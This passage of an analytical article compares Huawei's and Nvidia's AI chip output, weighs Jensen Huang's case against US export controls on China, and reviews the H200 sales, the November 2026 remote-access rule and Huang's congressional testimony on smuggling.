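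All this helps explain how Chinese models can trail by about half a year while Chinese chips trail by about four years. A developer needs access to good chips, whoever designed them. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips, and China has many times that number even if Huawei's output is at the low end of estimates. Distillation also saves some of the work. The shortage hurts more when a company wants to run many experiments at once or serve millions of customers. In August 2026 the 910C had sold out in China and domestic chips still could not fully replace the H200, according to *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China* (Liang, 2026).

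### Can electricity make up for weaker chips?

Huang's main reason for predicting a Chinese victory was cheap power. According to Paoli, Huang later told CSIS that China had "twice as much energy as we have as a nation" and that its capacity was growing "straight up" while America's stayed fairly flat. He added that an American data centre takes about three years to build.

Cheap electricity does little to offset the higher cost of Chinese chips. Matching one B300 at 4-bit work takes nearly nine Atlas 350 cards. At the 80,000 yuan that sellers were asking for a 950PR in the autumn of 2026, those cost about $100,000, against $40,000 for the B300. An American company paying ten cents per kilowatt-hour would spend about $1,200 a year to run the B300 around the clock. Even if power in China were literally free, as Huang put it, the saving would cover very little of the $60,000 difference.

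The *quantity* of electricity is a better argument. At two kilowatts per chip, including servers and cooling, Nvidia's 2026 output would need about 12 gigawatts. Raul Martynek, who runs an American data-centre company, expected only 5 to 7 gigawatts of new capacity in the United States in the year after December 2025. Some of Nvidia's chips will go to other countries, but a shortage of power could plausibly leave American companies with chips they can't switch on. China is unlikely to have this problem soon, because all the Ascend chips Huawei makes in 2026 would need 3 gigawatts at the same rate.

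China has enough electricity to run inefficient chips, but power can't replace chips that its factories haven't made. If half of Nvidia's 2026 output sat unused for lack of electricity, the other half would still provide 13 times as much compute as Huawei's entire production. Each site in China also has limited power. Liao said that the grid connection for a single campus was one reason Huawei designed its largest training clusters around roughly 200,000 chips.

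### The case that China will catch up quickly

Chip production gives some support to what Huang says about speed. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's production grew 88%, from 800,000 chips in 2025 to 1.5 million in 2026, while Nvidia's grew 31%. These rates are close to those Huang gave for the two countries' industries. If both companies kept growing at these rates, Huawei would match Nvidia's output in about four years.

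Huawei has also kept to its timetable fairly well. Xu promised the 950PR for the first quarter of 2026, and the Atlas 350 went on sale on 20 March, though Tom's Hardware noted that it had 1.56 petaflops and 112 gigabytes of memory instead of the 2 petaflops and 128 gigabytes he had announced. He promised the 950DT for the fourth quarter, and the first computing cluster built on it started work in November, according to ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026). Huawei Cloud began renting out Ascend 950 clusters in China on 30 September and abroad two months later, according to TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026). But Xu said in September that large-scale supply of 950DT systems would begin only around the end of the year.

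Huawei has since moved its next chip forward. Its roadmap had the Ascend 960 arriving at the end of 2027, but the 960DT is now due in the first quarter of that year. Its planned memory bandwidth is 9.6 terabytes per second, according to ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026). That would beat the Blackwell chips Nvidia launched in late 2024, putting Huawei a little over two years behind in bandwidth. But at 2 petaflops of 8-bit work, the 960DT would only just match Nvidia's H100 from 2022.

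Nvidia is speeding up as well. Huawei plans to double its chips' performance every year, but Epoch AI expects the lead of Nvidia's best chip to grow from about 7 times with the B300 to about 17.5 times in 2027. The growth in Huawei's chip numbers is also hard to sustain, because about 510,000 of its 2026 chips depend on stockpiled or smuggled foreign memory. Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei used only Chinese HBM, Nvidia's advantage in yearly compute output would fall from nearly 200 times in 2026 to 100 times in 2028. At that pace, Huawei would need another 13 years after 2028 to reach parity. Smuggling ten times as much HBM as Chinese factories supply would raise Huawei's 2028 output to only 11% of Nvidia's. Xu expects supply to catch up with demand around 2029 worldwide, and perhaps later in China.

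A faster route would need a technical surprise. China is developing its own EUV machines, but Epoch AI doesn't expect them to matter before 2030. Huawei's main hope is a technique it calls LogicFolding, which stacks two layers of circuits so that more transistors fit in the same area without finer printing. Huawei reports that its first folded phone chip, in 2026, has 54% more transistors per square millimetre and uses 41% less power. Folding a large, hot AI chip is much harder, partly because both layers must be free of defects. At the defect rate in the earlier example, about half of two-layer phone chips would work, but only 1 or 2% of stacks made from the largest AI dies would. Huawei plans its first folded Ascend AI chip for 2030, two years after Nvidia is expected to start stacking circuits that are already much denser.

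## Nvidia's stake and the case against export controls

Nvidia's chips are years ahead of Huawei's, so Chinese companies want to buy them. Huang called China "nanoseconds behind" while arguing that Washington should allow those sales. Nvidia would profit if he succeeded, and how much it would profit affects how far to trust him, though his argument could still be a good one.

### What China is worth to Nvidia

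Huang said on BG2 that Nvidia used to have 95% of the Chinese market, according to The Singju Post. The American controls of October 2022 did not end that business, because Nvidia could still sell weakened chips. Nvidia's *Segment Information*, a note to its annual accounts, gives its revenue from Chinese customers:

| Year ending | Revenue from China | Total revenue | China's share |
|---|---|---|---|
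| January 2024 | $12.3 billion | $60.9 billion | 20% |
| January 2025 | $25.0 billion | $130.5 billion | 19% |
| January 2026 | $19.7 billion | $215.9 billion | 9% |

These figures cover everything Nvidia sells, including gaming chips. They are also based on where the customer has its headquarters, so a chip that a Chinese company installs in Malaysia counts as Chinese revenue.

The drop in the last year came after Washington began requiring a licence for the H20 in April 2025. Nvidia (2025) reported that it had sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter and took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold chips and purchase commitments. The licences that followed in August brought in only about $60 million, according to Nvidia's *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations*. The government's 15% share of that would have been $9 million.

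Nvidia can easily afford to lose the H20, whose sales of $4.6 billion a quarter come to about $18 billion a year. Nvidia's total revenue was $115.8 billion in the quarter to October 2026, or about $18 billion every two weeks. It forecast $130 billion for the following quarter, assuming no revenue from AI chips for Chinese data centres, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion* (2026). Huang was already telling investors to leave China out when he spoke on BG2, but he added that anyone who thinks the Chinese market is unimportant "has their head deep in the sand".

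Huang was thinking of a much bigger market than the one Nvidia had lost. On the August 2025 earnings call, he estimated that China could be worth $50 billion to Nvidia that year if the company were allowed to sell competitive products there, and could grow by about 50% a year. At that rate, it would be worth $75 billion in 2026, or 18% of the roughly $424 billion in revenue Nvidia expects in its current financial year.

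The immediate gain would probably be smaller. Nvidia's executives called their growth forecast "supply-constrained" on the *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), meaning customers want more chips than Nvidia can supply. While that lasts, some of Nvidia's sales to China would replace sales to other customers.

Nvidia also has a longer-term interest in China. It warns investors that open-source models could reduce demand for its products if developers run them on competitors' platforms, and many of the best open-source models are Chinese. Nvidia therefore benefits from keeping Chinese developers on its platform, whether or not that benefits the United States.

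### The argument, step by step

Huang did not lay out his case formally on BG2, and Gerstner supplied some of the steps. Put together, it goes like this:

1. China is close behind the United States.
2. Export controls don't stop China, and they give Huawei a home market without its strongest competitor.
3. Selling Nvidia chips in China keeps Chinese developers on CUDA, Nvidia's software platform.
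4. So selling the chips helps the United States win.

Gerstner said that Huawei was paying for its plan to overtake Nvidia with "monopoly profits", and that competing in China would keep half the world's AI engineers in the American ecosystem. He also cited David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, who wanted faster export licences so that American chips and models would win around the world. But Gerstner admitted that China was "a harder argument" than the rest of the world.

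China trails the US by about half a year in AI models and about four years in chips, which are what Nvidia wants to sell. The first premise, that China is barely behind, is therefore roughly true of models but false of chips. The small gap in models shows that Chinese developers do well with the compute they have, but it doesn't show what they would do with more.

The second premise is right that the controls haven't stopped China, but their aim was to slow it down, so they should be judged against how China would have done without them. Epoch AI estimates that about 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, Croucher reported. American companies have far more money to spend, so the controls don't explain the whole difference. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told Congress that both the controls and a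 lack of capital leave Chinese laboratories short of compute.

Smuggling weakens the controls but doesn't cancel them. Epoch AI's central estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's AI compute. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, argued in his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that the next stage of AI would take millions of chips, and that even a million might be hard to smuggle. He seems to have underestimated the smugglers, because SemiAnalysis now estimates that about a million chips have been diverted. But he was right that AI would need millions of chips, and Nvidia will probably ship the equivalent of 23 million H100s in 2026 alone.

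Huang has a stronger case when he says that the controls help Huawei. According to ifeng, Eric Xu has said that Huawei's Ascend chips now have a larger share of the Chinese market than Nvidia's. Huawei can spend the profits on designing better chips. But Huawei is limited by supply and has sold out, so losing customers would do little to slow it down. The Chinese government also protects Huawei by telling companies not to buy from Nvidia, and lifting the US controls wouldn't change that.

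The third premise, about CUDA, is well supported. DeepSeek, for example, returned to Nvidia after it tried and failed to train on Huawei's chips. But developers who use smuggled or rented Nvidia chips also use CUDA, so legal sales are only one way to keep them on it. And the US government has cut off one Nvidia chip after another since 2022, so a sensible Chinese company would want an alternative supplier even if the next Nvidia chip were freely on sale.

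### If China is close, why would it buy?

The premises are also in tension. If Huawei's chips were as good and as plentiful as Nvidia's, American sales would add little to what China can do, but Chinese companies would have little reason to buy. The further behind Huawei is, the more reason they have to buy and the more the sales would add.

If Chinese companies spent $25 billion on H200s, as much as they spent on all Nvidia products in the company's best year in China, they would get about 830,000 chips at an assumed $30,000 each. An H200 calculates as fast as an H100, so this would be nearly as much compute as everything Huawei is expected to make in 2026 (880,000 H100-equivalents). Doubling Nvidia's sales to $50 billion would also double the compute China gets, to almost twice Huawei's expected output.

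Huang's best reply is that keeping China dependent on Nvidia is worth letting its developers have better chips now. They would go on writing software for an American platform, and Huawei would lose the customers and revenue it needs to build a rival one. In ten years the United States might be better off if China uses Nvidia's chips than if it uses Huawei's and exports them to everyone else.

That is a serious argument, but Huang's claim at CSIS that America is "generations ahead" supports it better than "nanoseconds" does, because developers will accept depending on a foreign supplier if its chips are much better than domestic ones. The argument also has a timing problem. Losing customers would hurt Huawei most once it could make enough chips to compete for them, which is still years away on Epoch AI's forecasts. Until then, Nvidia's sales would give China compute without hurting Huawei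 much.

Croucher gives a newer reason for keeping the controls, which is that AI has begun to speed up AI research. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving at about 1.9 times their rate before October 2025, probably mostly because the company used AI in its own work. If automated researchers run on chips, a lead in compute could turn into a growing lead in models, and each chip sold to China would do the United States more harm. Public model scores don't show a growing lead yet, as the Chinese lag was about as long in September 2026 as a year earlier.

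Supporters of the controls also risk favouring them whatever happens, if they conclude that the controls are working whenever China lags and need tightening whenever it catches up.

### What happened when Washington allowed sales

In December 2025, days after Huang's CSIS talk, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The H200 was much better than the H20, though a generation behind Nvidia's best chip. The Commerce Department began considering sales case by case in January 2026, and in February it licensed small amounts for particular customers. The chips have to pass through the United States for inspection and incur a 25% import tariff there, which gives the government its share of the proceeds without an export tax.

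By late April Nvidia had earned nothing from the H200 licences, and it told investors it still did not know whether China would let the chips in. In the quarter to July its H200 sales were less than $900 million, under 1% of data-centre revenue. Nvidia's forecasts continued to assume no revenue from China.

This is the closest thing to a test of Huang's advice, and it went badly for him. Beijing kept most of the market closed even after Washington relaxed the rules. Huang could fairly object that small quantities of an older chip with a 25% surcharge are a poor test. Gerstner had suggested on BG2 that China turned down the H20 because it felt it was being sent outdated chips, and Huang replied that the H20 was "really quite spectacular still". A better offer might succeed, but it would have to include better chips, which would also do more for China's AI.

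In November 2026 the US reversed course and tightened its controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) announced a rule to stop Chinese companies from getting around the controls by using American chips remotely. It was an interim final rule, which takes effect before the government has considered public comments, and it came into force on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies with a Chinese headquarters or parent. It also requires a licence to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, with an exemption for qualifying American companies.

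*Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) called the rule the first policy response to the scandal around Huang, although Morrison Foerster noted that parts of it had been generally expected. The rule should also provide evidence on the CUDA premise. Chinese developers who rented Nvidia chips in Malaysia were writing for CUDA, and if they lose access, some will have to choose between smuggled chips and Huawei's. If many of them move to Huawei and stay there, Huang will have been right about the CUDA premise.

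### "Doesn't make me wrong"

Gerstner told Huang that a sceptic would say he just wants to sell more chips and doesn't care what that means for America. Huang answered that wanting America's economy and technology industry to grow "doesn't make me wrong". That changed the motive in question, because the sceptic had accused him of wanting *Nvidia* to grow.

Huang's financial interest doesn't invalidate his argument, since whether China is close depends on what Chinese companies can do. If he had offered measurements, it would be a mistake to dismiss them because he sells chips. But he offered only his word, and how much that counts as evidence depends on whether he would have made the same claim if it were false.

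A speaker's motive can make a statement very weak evidence without making it any less likely to be true. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose you think it equally likely that China is close to the US in AI and that it isn't. If a disinterested expert would say "close" 80% of the time if it were true and 20% of the time if it were false, hearing the expert say it should raise your confidence from 50% to 80% (0.8/(0.8 + 0.2)). If someone who profits from the claim would say it 95% of the time if it were true and 80% of the time if it were false, hearing it from him should raise your confidence only to 54% (0.95/(0.95 + 0.8)).

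Huang benefits from making China look close when he lobbies for permission to sell there, and from making Nvidia look far ahead when he talks to customers and investors. That may explain why he said "nanoseconds" in September and "generations ahead" in December. Nvidia's financial filings deserve more trust than either remark, because misleading investors in them can bring legal penalties.

American AI companies that favour export controls should get the same scrutiny. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, whose models are often cheaper, and it also needs Nvidia's chips. Nvidia reported in its November results that it had expanded Anthropic's access to its newest chips through cloud providers. When chips are scarce, keeping them out of China leaves more for Anthropic and weakens its rivals. Amodei may well be sincere, as Huang may be, but Amodei's support for the controls is weak evidence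 that they are good for the country. His call in September 2026 for the industry to slow down deserves more weight, since slowing down would seem to cost his own company money.

### Huang before Congress

Huang's statements about chip smuggling are a further reason for caution. In 2025 he said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". On 1 December 2026 two House committees questioned him in private for more than 11 hours. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026), he said that he had seen reports of smuggling and did not deny them, but he would not say whether he stood by his earlier remarks. That account, written by the committee's Republican majority, is openly hostile to him. Two days after the interview, though, he told the Senate Banking Committee in public, "I do believe that computers are being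 smuggled with our chips in it," as Mollman and Feldman (2026) reported in *Jensen Huang hearing*.

Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, accused Huang of having "repeatedly lied" to justify his sales to China (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). If he knew about the smuggling, he misled people. He may instead have believed what he said, but then he was making confident public statements about something he hadn't looked into. In either case, what he said about his own company's products was wrong, and it suited Nvidia.

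Warren's main objection was that the Chinese military could use American technology against the United States. Huang had once been sure that China wasn't using American chips to train its weapons, according to CBS News' *Huang's testimony contrasts with past remarks on China and chips* (2026). In the House interview, he said he was not aware of the Chinese military using Nvidia's chips and would defer to the government on military uses. This leaves a large gap in his argument that selling the chips is good for America. Croucher cites a Reuters report that a blacklisted Chinese university with military links bought two H200s in October 2026 and rented access to more. Two chips are far too few to train a large model, but the conditions on H200 sales were supposed to exclude such buyers.

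Huang may also have a conflict of interest. He reportedly had an undisclosed affair with Alice Huang (no relation), a former chief executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia chips and rents computing power to Chinese customers. Some officials suspect that she was a Chinese spy. He has admitted to extramarital affairs and to being in contact with her, but he denies giving her confidential information or believing that she was a spy. Megaspeed denies that its chips reached China.

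Huang's written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), does not estimate how far behind China is. It says only that Nvidia wants to "keep America in the lead", which assumes that America is ahead. It also sets out three principles: the world's AI should run on American technology, America should get the most advanced chips first and have more of them than any other country, and open models are important to innovation.

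The first principle is the case he made on BG2. The second limits the first, because a government that wants to guarantee that America has more of the best chips than China may have to restrict what Nvidia sells to China. Huang didn't say how many chips China could buy before the two principles conflicted.
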